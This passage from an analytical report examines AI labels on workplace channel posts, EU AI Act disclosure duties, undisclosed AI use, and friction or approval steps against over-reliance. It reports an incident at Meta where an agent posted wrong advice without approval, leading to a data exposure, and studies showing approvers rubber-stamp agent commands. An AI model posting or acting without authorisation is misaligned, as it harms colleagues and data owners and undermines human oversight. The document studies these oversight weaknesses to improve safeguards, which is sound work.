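Even the effect on accuracy ratings may have been partly due to unfamiliarity with generative AI. Wang and colleagues first gave half the participants a short, neutral description of the technology. The results imply that the label reduced accuracy ratings by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the description and about 0.08 among those who had. The researchers ran the survey in mid-2024, when more than half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure. Employees who see an agent's posts every day might hardly react to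 the label.

Other studies have produced mixed results. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people saw the source of advice as less competent when they learned it was an AI, but were just as willing to use the advice. In another, people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In a small 2026 study, *The Transparency Trap*, participants' trust in advisory texts averaged 3.94 out of 5 and stayed high whatever disclaimer they saw.

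The best available comparison for wrong advice that people might act on is Gaube and colleagues' experiment with physicians. Labelling a diagnosis as an AI's made no reliable difference to how much harm a wrong diagnosis did. An identity label appears on both an agent's right and wrong answers, so it doesn't directly help readers tell them apart. It can help only if readers also know something else, such as which kinds of question the agent often gets wrong.

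### Messages without a label

Labelling some messages can also change how people read the others. Psychologists first noticed this with warnings on false news. When only some stories carried a warning, people found the rest more believable, apparently because they assumed someone had checked the unlabelled stories. This is called the implied truth effect, and according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even when participants know how the labelling works.

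An experiment with images found a similar effect, even though an AI label doesn't mean that a message is false. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe the claims that came with them, whether true or false. It also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

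Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging whether the claim was true. If readers of a channel did the same with a label on an agent's posts, they would believe fewer of the agent's errors, but they would also reject some of its right answers and believe more of their colleagues' mistakes. The effect may be weaker in a channel, because a photograph can seem to prove that an event happened in a way that a colleague's text can't.

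Readers can reasonably trust unlabelled posts somewhat more once AI posts start to be labelled, but they will trust them too much if they assume that people wrote all of them. Suppose people wrote 50 of a channel's 100 posts and are wrong 5% of the time, while AI wrote the other 50 and is wrong 20% of the time. Without labels, 12.5% of the posts are wrong. If 30 of the AI posts are then labelled, 9.3% of the remaining 70 are wrong, but readers who assume that people wrote all 70 will expect only 5% to be wrong.

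Labels in a channel will often be incomplete in this way. An agent that posts through its own account is easy to label, but an answer that an employee pastes from a chatbot has a label only if the employee adds one. Automatic labelling also misses many AI posts. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads containing standard AI markers received a label. They conclude that a missing label is not good evidence that a post is free of AI.

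Labels could also have the opposite effect, by reminding people that AI is present and making them suspicious of everything. In an older experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants thought the profiles were a mix of AI and human writing. A channel with both agents and people has a similar mix. But when Wang and colleagues labelled a single article, readers did not become more worried about misinformation in general.

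Using AI may not reduce readers' trust in a writer when nobody labels the text or raises the question. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general loss of trust in unlabelled posts that an AI had altered. The paper contrasts this with earlier evidence that wrongly labelling human writing as AI-assisted lowers trust. If a label can reduce trust when AI use alone does not, employees have a reason to leave it off, and even fewer of the AI-assisted posts in a channel would be labelled.

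### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to AI systems designed to interact directly with people. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI by the time they first interact with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the purpose is to help people make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and adjust their trust. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

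There is no general exception for workplaces. A company that develops a chatbot for its own staff counts as its provider and has the same duty as a company that sells one. But the duty doesn't apply when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with an AI. (There is another exception for some systems used to investigate crime.)

The Commission wants the exception limited to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". In its examples, the AI is obvious in an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI, and in a coding chatbot available only to professional developers. It is not obvious in a help-desk chatbot if users might think a person wrote the replies. An agent called "Claude" in a channel of trained engineers would therefore probably qualify, while one with a human name and photo that answers questions from the whole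 company probably would not.

Whether disclosure is required also depends on how an answer reaches the channel. The Commission states that agents should disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. An agent that posts unreviewed answers through an employee's account would therefore probably have to identify itself. The duty doesn't apply if the employee properly reviews an answer and sends it, or if someone passes on an AI's answer that they received privately. It is less clear whether the duty covers colleagues who only read an agent's reply to someone else. Under the guidelines, interaction is a two-way exchange, but an AI can start one by posting something that prompts a person to respond.

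Article 50's other duties do less for readers of a channel:

- **Machine-readable marks.** Providers must mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. The Commission makes an exception for strictly technical output that only a limited group within the organisation will see, if safeguards keep it from leaving the company. Computer code is also exempt. In any case, a reader can't see these marks without a detection tool.
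- **Labels on published text.** Organisations that use AI to write about matters of public interest must label the published text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission doesn't count posts on internal company networks as published.

A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. It did not delay the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

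For most systems, the Commission expects that one prominent notice before each person's first interaction will be enough. A notice in a manual or the terms of use is not enough, because people can easily miss it. More sensitive uses may need reminders, including those where people have to stay aware of what an agent is doing and keep control of it. The notice doesn't have to describe the agent's typical errors or state whether anyone has checked its answer. A company can therefore comply by using the kind of identity label that had no detectable effect in either 2026 experiment. The law's aim of preventing over-reliance therefore seems optimistic, at least where people already know they are dealing with an AI.

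The disclosure duty in Article 50 may do more for accountability. If an agent's post identifies both the agent and the employee it is acting for, colleagues know whom to ask about it and can count the agent's mistakes separately from the employee's own. But if a colleague copies the post into another channel without saying where it came from, readers there will see only the colleague's name, and Article 50 doesn't require the colleague to add a label.

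## Why do senders leave AI use undisclosed, and what do recipients want to know?

People who disclose that an AI helped with their work tend to lose some of their readers' trust. Many also don't disclose it because they assume readers already know. Some recipients want to be told, but when Microsoft employees described good practice in their own words, they mentioned disclosure much less often than reading and checking the work before sending it.

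### What disclosure costs the sender

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. In every one, participants trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's report on the work, gives three examples. Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor used AI for grading, by 18% when investors saw a firm disclose AI use in its advertisements, and by 20% when graphic designers disclosed it to clients. Participants who often used AI themselves reacted the same way. Trust also fell when senders softened the disclosure, for example by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed it.

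In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants were told that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw no mention of AI. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 among those told about ChatGPT and 2.81 among the rest, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. Because the sample was small, the true gap could be close to zero or nearly twice as large, although a replication found the same pattern.

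Participants who saw the disclosure also rated the director as less committed and less authentic, and the director's way of working as less typical. Schilke and Reimann argue that people first see AI use as abnormal, which then makes them doubt the person's effort and sincerity. If so, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes normal. But participants gave all these ratings in one sitting, so it is hard to confirm that the judgments form in that order. People expect a dismissal letter to receive personal attention, so an engineer who discloses AI help with a database command may lose less trust than the director did.

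Disclosing AI use may make readers trust the sender less without protecting them, because labels identifying advice as coming from an AI have had little measurable effect on how far people follow it.

Schilke told Ober that trust falls even further when a third party reveals someone's AI use than when the person discloses it. Whether silence is safer therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, silence loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is below 50%. For a single short post, the chance is probably far lower, since people are poor at recognising AI text.

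Colleagues who share a channel for years have more chances to be caught leaving AI use undisclosed. In a hypothetical case where each undisclosed post has a 2% chance of exposure, someone who makes 50 of them has about a 64% chance of being caught at least once. If admitting to AI use reduces trust only the first time, disclosing it early would be the better choice. Silence is therefore probably more tempting for a freelancer on a one-off job than for a permanent member of a team.

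### Senders who think readers already know

*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that most freelancers who kept quiet about using AI did not do so out of fear. The researchers interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 more and 145 clients. Of the 41 interviewed, 16 disclosed AI use only if a client asked, which was the most common approach. Five volunteered it, and three avoided disclosing it at all. The others decided case by case, or mentioned AI while stressing that they had stayed in control.

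Many freelancers thought there was nothing to reveal. In the survey, 63.5% believed that clients could usually tell from the work alone if AI had been used. One said that if clients didn't mention it, "I assume that's a silent 'yes'". Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence in spotting AI at 3.11 out of 5. About 26% of clients expected workers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only about 9% of workers said they would.

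Correcting the freelancers' mistaken belief that clients can tell when they use AI could make them more or less likely to disclose it. Someone who stays silent because disclosure seems redundant might start disclosing, but someone who is worried about losing work would learn that they are unlikely to be caught.

A company policy may not settle when to disclose AI use either. Hwang and colleagues showed 100 other freelancers policies that clients had written. When a policy allowed AI for some tasks, most clients thought disclosure was unnecessary, but about half the freelancers thought they would have to disclose without being asked. When a policy banned AI, clients expected freelancers to report any use, but freelancers often saw the ban as a reason to keep quiet, because disclosure would prove they had broken it. Freelancers were more willing to disclose under policies that encouraged AI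 use. A team that wants honest disclosure in its channel therefore has to permit the uses it wants people to report and specify which ones they should mention.

Senders may also be unable to say accurately what the AI contributed. *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Zindulka and colleagues in which people often forgot where content came from, especially when they did some steps themselves and left others to an AI. An engineer who discusses a fault with a chatbot for an hour may not know whose idea the final diagnosis was.

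### What Microsoft employees expect of each other

The best evidence on what recipients want comes from *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. An optional question asked what respondents considered good and bad professional practice "when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you". They sorted 991 of the answers by topic, and one answer could cover several.

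| What respondents raised | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The sender should read and verify the work before sharing it | 63.6% |
| The sender should understand the work well enough to judge it and answer for it | 21.8% |
| The sender shouldn't leave the reader to do skipped work | 18.9% |
| The sender should challenge the AI's answer, not just accept it | 16.6% |
| The sender should say that AI was used, and how much | 11.9% |
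| AI use needs no special disclosure, or failing to use AI is the real lapse | 5.0% |
| The sender should say what they checked | 4.8% |

These are the shares of people who thought to mention each point, so they don't measure support for it. Someone who wrote only "read it before you send it" might also want to know that an AI was involved. The question was about practice, so people probably thought more readily of what senders should do than of what they should say. Far more than 4.8% might have agreed that senders should say what they checked if the survey had included a direct question about it.

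Microsoft is also an unusual workplace because it sells AI tools, and about 70% of respondents used AI several times a day. Recipients at a company where AI use is rarer might care more about being told about it. Only about one in ten invited employees returned the survey, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

The answers suggest why so few people are satisfied with a label that only discloses AI use. Many respondents objected to carelessness more than to AI. One was happy for colleagues to work through a problem with AI if they were "clear what & how much" they had validated. When senders didn't say what they had checked, some readers looked for clues. In 76 answers, respondents treated stock phrasing or formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the work. But AI-like wording doesn't reliably show whether anyone checked the content.

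### Passing the check to the reader

Fourteen respondents complained about colleagues who send AI output with a request to verify it. One said it was "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME". Another described a colleague who used AI to summarise a document the respondent had written, then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct.

Only fourteen people (1.4% of those who answered) made this complaint, but it is a sharper version of the common one that AI saves the sender's time and takes up the reader's. Readers who see a "please verify" notice know not to assume that anyone has checked the content, but they don't know what needs checking or why the sender couldn't do it. A request such as "I've tested the command, but could someone from security check the permissions?" is different, because the sender has checked what they can and is asking for expertise they lack.

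The general notice wastes more time in a shared channel. If the sender skips a ten-minute check and ten readers each do it instead, the team spends 100 minutes to save ten. If each reader assumes somebody else will do it, nobody checks the answer. An agent that ends every post with a warning that it may be wrong creates the same problem each time it posts.

Skipping checks can be a rational choice for senders, not only a result of laziness or overconfidence. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a rational worker who decides how much to hand to an AI and how carefully to verify the result. The worker's incentives can differ from the employer's, so some workers benefit most from delegating too much and checking too little. In the model, a tiny difference in people's ability to verify can lead to very different behaviour. The same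 logic applies in a channel when the sender would do all the work of checking and readers would get most of the benefit.

Surveys give a rough idea of how much time recipients spend dealing with poor AI output. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and at Stanford University use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't move the task forward. In their first survey, reported by Fortune (2025), 40% of 1,150 US employees had received workslop in the past month. Recipients spent just under two hours dealing with each instance, and the researchers valued this time at $186 a month per employee.

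Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp researcher, told Jacobs, a journalist writing for an accountancy magazine, that recipients' two hours were only about 20 minutes more than they would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. On that estimate, the added cost is about a sixth of the published figure, or $31 a month. The 20 minutes is uncertain, because recipients can only guess how long they would have spent on work that a colleague never produced. The sender may also have saved more time than the recipient lost, in which case the company gained overall.

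*Workslop*, a later survey of 962 US desk workers, found that 38% had received such work and spent about 3.4 hours a month on it, while 52.7% admitted to sending some. People were more likely to send it if they trusted AI highly, had little control over how they used it, or worked for organisations that encouraged AI use. Recipients saw senders as less trustworthy and reliable. Senders who hide AI use to protect their reputation may therefore still damage it if the work is poor.

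Both surveys covered only work that recipients had already recognised as bad. They leave out wrong answers that looked fine and that someone acted on, as happened at Meta, and the harm from those could be much larger.

### What a sender could say

A sender can tell readers several things about an AI-assisted answer, and each helps with a different decision.

| What the sender states | Example | What it helps a reader decide | What it leaves open |
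|---|---|---|---|
| AI was used | "Claude drafted this" | Which kinds of error to look for | Whether anyone has checked it |
| Sources | "Based on the March access guide" | Whether the source is current, and whether to open it | Whether the AI read it correctly |
| Checks done | "I ran this on the test server, not the live one" | Which checks to skip and which to do | Whether the check was a good one |
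| Who answers for it | "Alice approved this" | Whom to ask first, and whom to tell if it fails | Whether Alice is right |

The statement about checks probably saves readers the most time. Suppose an AI's answers are wrong 20% of the time, a mistake wastes 100 minutes, and a reader could catch it with a ten-minute check. Acting on an unchecked answer wastes 20 minutes on average, so a reader who knows only that an AI wrote it should check. Now suppose the sender has run a test that catches three-quarters of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. About 6% of the answers that pass are wrong, so acting on one wastes 6 minutes on average, less than the check would take, and readers can reasonably skip it. If the sender ran the test but didn't mention it, every careful reader would still spend ten minutes checking.

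This only works if the statement is true and specific. Someone can write "Reviewed by a human" after a quick glance, but "I ran this on the test server at 10:40" is harder to fake because a colleague can ask for the output. Schilke and Reimann found that a general assurance of human review didn't prevent the loss of trust. A specific account of a test might work better, but none of these studies compared the four statements in an experiment.

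A record of AI use can't replace naming someone who answers for the work. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that disclosure can reveal an AI's involvement but not who understands and endorses the result. In a proposal for an academic workshop, Imteyaz and colleagues similarly expect that people given a complete log of a project's AI use would still be unable to say whose position won a disagreement or who should answer for a wrong conclusion. Their argument is most convincing for a long report that several people wrote with AI. For a command posted in a channel, a log can at least show which document the AI opened and whether anyone ran a test.

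### When an agent posts by itself

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest attaching a short summary to AI-supported work of who is accountable, what the AI contributed, what has been checked and by whom, and what remains unresolved. The AI would draft the summary from its record of the work, and the sender would confirm and complete it. When an agent posts without approval, no sender is there to confirm the summary.

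The agent's software can still supply part of the information. It can identify the agent as an AI, link the documents it opened and attach the results of any tests it ran. It can also add "No person has reviewed this answer", which would be more useful than a general warning about mistakes, provided the software removes the line once someone has reviewed the answer. At Meta, a note that the engineer who started the agent had not approved the reply would have been more informative than the footer.

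Many Microsoft employees think an agent can't be accountable for its advice. In 59% of their explanations for giving low ratings to qualities such as ownership in an AI, respondents said that accountability had to stay with people. Some of those who wanted disclosure also objected to colleagues letting an agent act unattended in their name.

It isn't obvious who should take the role. The employee who tagged the agent probably asked because they didn't know the answer. The person who set up the agent may understand the software but not the permissions system it is describing, and the engineer who runs that system may not know that the agent has posted. If the agent posts unprompted, nobody asked for the answer. A company would have to assign someone in advance, perhaps by topic, and give them time to read the agent's posts.

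If every post names the person responsible for the agent, readers may assume that person has approved the answer. A note could read, "Alice is responsible for this agent's answers about access, but she hasn't reviewed this one." This is clumsy, but it lets readers know whom to ask and that they should ask before acting.

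## Does friction make people check before they act?

A note saying that nobody has reviewed an answer helps only if readers act on it. Friction is a deliberate step or delay that makes someone think, check or ask for approval before posting or acting. In experiments, friction has often made people follow wrong advice less often, but it has also tended to make them reject more correct advice. People also get used to steps they repeat many times a day. None of these experiments took place in a workplace channel, so the size of the effects there is unknown.

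### Where a step can go

A company can add friction before an agent posts, while colleagues read the answer, or before anyone acts on it.

| Where the step falls | Examples | Advantage in a shared channel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent posts | A person approves the reply | One check protects every reader | The approver may not know the subject |
| While a colleague reads | A delay, or giving one's own answer first | The reader may notice a conflict with what they know | It slows every reader, including those who won't act |
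| Before anyone acts | A second reviewer, a test run, a permission check | It works whoever wrote the answer | People can skip it unless software enforces it |

Researchers have mostly tested friction that people encounter while reading. The best evidence on approvals comes from a coding agent that asks its user for permission to run commands.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

The best-known experiment on friction, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates ChatGPT. Its 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to add, and it was right about what to remove 75% of the time.

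Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others faced one of three cognitive forcing functions, steps designed to interrupt quick, automatic judgment. They answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing function. The first group picked the right ingredient 8% of the time and the second group 27%, while people with no AI picked it 49% of the time. The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. When the researchers also counted the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically reliable.

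Forcing functions didn't improve accuracy overall. Participants picked the right ingredient for 57% of meals with a forcing function and 56% without one. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse when it was right. Their accuracy on those meals, estimated from the averages, was roughly 67% with a forcing function and 72% without.

Participants found the forcing functions more complex and liked them slightly less (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), although the difference in liking may be due to chance. Across the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A team that picks its safeguards based on staff preference could easily pick a weak one.

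The benefit also depended on the person. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who said they enjoy mental effort. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not reliable. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler choice of what to remove, so the gap may matter mainly for harder questions.

The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show which is best. Writing a diagnosis before reading the agent's post would suit an engineer who already has a hunch about a fault. It would do little for someone who asked the channel because they had no idea, and nobody would want to do it for every post in a busy thread.

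### Reminders, highlights and missing answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three kinds of friction on advice from GPT-4o with 400 people. Everyone answered each question alone before seeing the advice, so the experiment measured the effect of adding further friction to that step. One version of the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability. A third argued for an answer without stating it.

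The table shows the results for two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% | (comparison) |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | About the same |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | Longer |
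| With the answer implied but not stated | 37% | 42% | Longest |

Only the reminder reliably improved how well participants told correct advice from incorrect advice. Highlighting and implied answers reduced over-reliance more than the reminder did, but participants also seemed to reject more correct advice, though those increases were not reliable on their own. None of the three versions made participants' final answers reliably more accurate.

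If the estimates are right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, leaving the answer implied helps only when the agent is wrong in at least 30% of its disagreements with the reader. Below that, right advice is so much more common than wrong advice that the loss from rejecting it (8 percentage points) outweighs the gain from rejecting wrong advice (19 points).

The reminder may not help with other tasks. When the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar, it did not reliably improve their use of the advice. Leaving out the final number reduced the share who moved at all toward unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share who moved toward helpful advice, from 91% to 67%. Leaving out the number also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first answer. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, while an employee might see the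 same reminder under an agent's posts thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

Links to sources make checking easier but don't require it. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make checking easier from those that make an answer look more authoritative. Sources can do both. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered factual questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources to the AI's bare answers reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%, although the increase was not reliable by itself.

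Showing sources with an AI's answers is one of the few changes that seem to help both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Participants spent about 30 extra seconds per question when the AI was wrong and 11 when it was right. But they opened a source for only about 28% of the answers, and they still accepted most of the wrong ones. Sources also made them more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong.

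### Delays and questions

Waiting for an answer doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply. The delay didn't detectably change how people used the assistant, such as how often they sent new prompts. But people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the replies as more thoughtful and more useful than people who waited 2 seconds did, often because they took the wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

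The tasks had no right answers, so this experiment can't show whether a delay makes people follow more wrong advice, but it suggests that a delay alone could make an agent's answer more persuasive. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants had a puzzle to work on during the 30-second wait, whereas someone waiting for a reply in a channel may switch to another task.

Questions make people do something during the pause, but it matters which questions they are asked. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, one considered what would happen if a key step changed, one did both, and one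 had no questions.

The group that was asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the "what if" group accepted the most. Those two groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the group with no questions. The questions had no reliable effect on how often people rejected sound plans or how demanding they found the tasks. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people asked about assumptions were less likely to give accurate feedback than people with no questions. The paper presents this as consistent with the first analysis, but the effect is in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that questions about assumptions reduce over-reliance.

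In interviews with 12 other people, participants often went back to plan steps and source documents they had skipped, which suggests how such questions might help. One complained that the "what if" questions "interrupted my thought process". Participants in the main experiment rated both sets of questions together as the most helpful, although the combination did not reliably improve their judgments.

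People also find ways around friction. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people six deliberately awkward chatbots for short writing tasks. One required a prompt of at least 20 words, one asked users to draft their own reply first, and one showed its answer only while the user held down four keys. All six increased workload and the time taken, and made people feel more ownership of the result. Participants changed how they worked to fit the constraints, and spent some of their extra effort managing the interface. In early tests, people could get around a minimum length by padding, so Chen and Gero made the software reject repeated text. If a channel required people to write a reason before acting on an agent's answer, many would probably write something like "looks fine".

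### Short training

Training is an alternative to friction that doesn't slow people down every time. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short text on AI literacy with 36 Estonian students in their final year of secondary school. Some read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, while the others read only a general introduction. All of them then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong.

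| Result | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Average time to decide | 1.64 minutes | 1.56 minutes |

The fall in over-reliance was not statistically reliable, but the rise in under-reliance was. The text didn't make students take longer over their decisions, which suggests it made them more suspicious without making them check more. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a useful reduction in over-reliance.

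Rejecting wrong advice often didn't lead the students to the right answer either. They rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times and chose the right answer in 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have given 25%.

Other studies of warnings and training have had conflicting results. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. One of the texts warned of a specific weakness, that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data. Peters and Scharlau tested a more general call for scepticism, asking people to classify images with help from an AI whose advice deteriorated during the experiment. According to TRR 318, the research centre behind the work, telling participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

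Longer training with practice looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a workshop that made middle-school students better at judging an AI's answers in science tasks and modestly raised their scores. According to AI for Education's summary of the study, *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, the workshop lasted two hours and taught habits such as asking follow-up questions. The 76 students who attended asked them 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the 40 who did not attend. For employees, the equivalent might be practice in finding errors in their own agent's past answers, but these studies didn't test that.

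Making people care more about accuracy only partly protects them from bad AI advice. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a 2026 experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Paying participants for accuracy raised their share of right answers from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people got without AI.

### Approval by reflex

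Requiring approval for every post before it appears is a safeguard only if the approver reads carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having a human overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. They write that AI products come with instructions to review and double-check, but provide almost none of the means to do so. They also argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills overseers need.

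People can end up paying little attention to what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at these requests. Users approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but most were probably safe, so the figure alone is weak evidence that people weren't checking.

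Better evidence comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

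Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made the automatic check the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose own systems are at risk. The article doesn't report how often the automatic check wrongly blocked safe commands. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is very low, and a wrong explanation in fluent prose would usually be harder to spot than a dangerous command, both for people and for an automatic check.

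People were more selective about larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. They may have rejected many because they wanted something different rather than because they saw a danger, but they had at least read them. An approval request for a channel post should therefore probably show the whole reply and who will see it, rather than just a small "Allow this action?" box, which encourages people to approve by reflex.

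According to Anthropic, 62% of users had also either used a mode that skips Claude Code's permission requests or turned off the requests for shell commands, which can change or delete files. People have a reason to remove friction that keeps interrupting safe work, but then it's also missing when a command is dangerous.

### When a check is worth its cost

Few checks catch every error, so a check pays for itself when

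chance of error × share of errors caught × loss from an error > cost of the check.

Suppose 5% of an agent's answers about a database are wrong, a test run catches 80% of the errors, and acting on a wrong answer costs 40 hours of staff time. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 hours, so it is worth making if it takes less than that. (These figures are invented, like the others in this part.)

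A second check saves less time than the first. If the test never rejects a right answer, only about 1% of the answers that pass it are wrong. A reviewer who would independently catch 80% of those errors saves an average of about 20 minutes per answer. The saving is smaller if the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the test.

Even a poor check passes this calculation if it takes little time, so passing doesn't make a check good enough. Without any check, the expected loss in the database example is 2 hours per answer. An approver who catches errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would spend a few seconds and reduce the loss to about 1.7 hours, while the test run would reduce it to 0.4 hours. The approval is worth having only if it doesn't replace the test. A team that sees "approved" on a post may well skip the test, and would then be worse off.

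Besides taking the checker's time, a check can lead people to discard right answers, as several of the experiments found, and the delay can do harm. If a service is down and each hour of downtime wastes ten hours of staff time, an hour-long check uses up 11 hours, including the checker's own, far more than the 1.6 it saves. A quicker check, or a change that the team can easily reverse, would be better.

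The amount of friction should therefore depend on what the reader is about to do. Asking where to find a form needs none. For changing a setting on a test server, a link to the source is probably enough. Deleting data, moving money or changing who can see customer records justifies a required test and a second person's approval. These actions are fairly rare in most teams, so people would have less chance to get used to these checks. Anthropic makes a similar exception for high-stakes changes to live systems, which it still recommends that people review themselves.

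Building these steps into the system that people are changing is safer than building them into the channel. An agent may not detect that its answer affects access to data, and readers can't always tell that an AI wrote a post. A permission system that requires a second approval does so whether the instructions came from an agent, a colleague or a colleague's chatbot.

### Which steps could have helped at Meta

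At Meta, an agent posted wrong advice without approval, and an employee who followed it exposed data. Press accounts don't describe the employee's change in detail, so we can only infer which steps would have prevented the exposure.

The most obvious friction to add is requiring approval before the agent posts. The engineer who started the agent might have missed the error, especially if they were used to approving its requests. But if they only wanted the analysis for themselves, they might have refused a request to post it to the forum even without noticing the error.

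Friction while reading would probably have helped less. The post already carried a notice that it came from an AI. Asking the employee for their own answer first might not have helped much, since they had asked the question and presumably didn't know the answer. A delay would have helped only if someone had used the time to check the advice or correct it.

A check at the moment of the change looks the most reliable, because it would also have worked if a person had given the same bad advice. The system could have listed who would gain access to which data, and required the data's owner to approve the change before it was applied. The owner could have spotted the mistake much more easily from a long list of people with no reason to see the data than from a flaw in a technical explanation. This assumes that the system could work out the effects in advance, and that the owner would read the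 list before approving.
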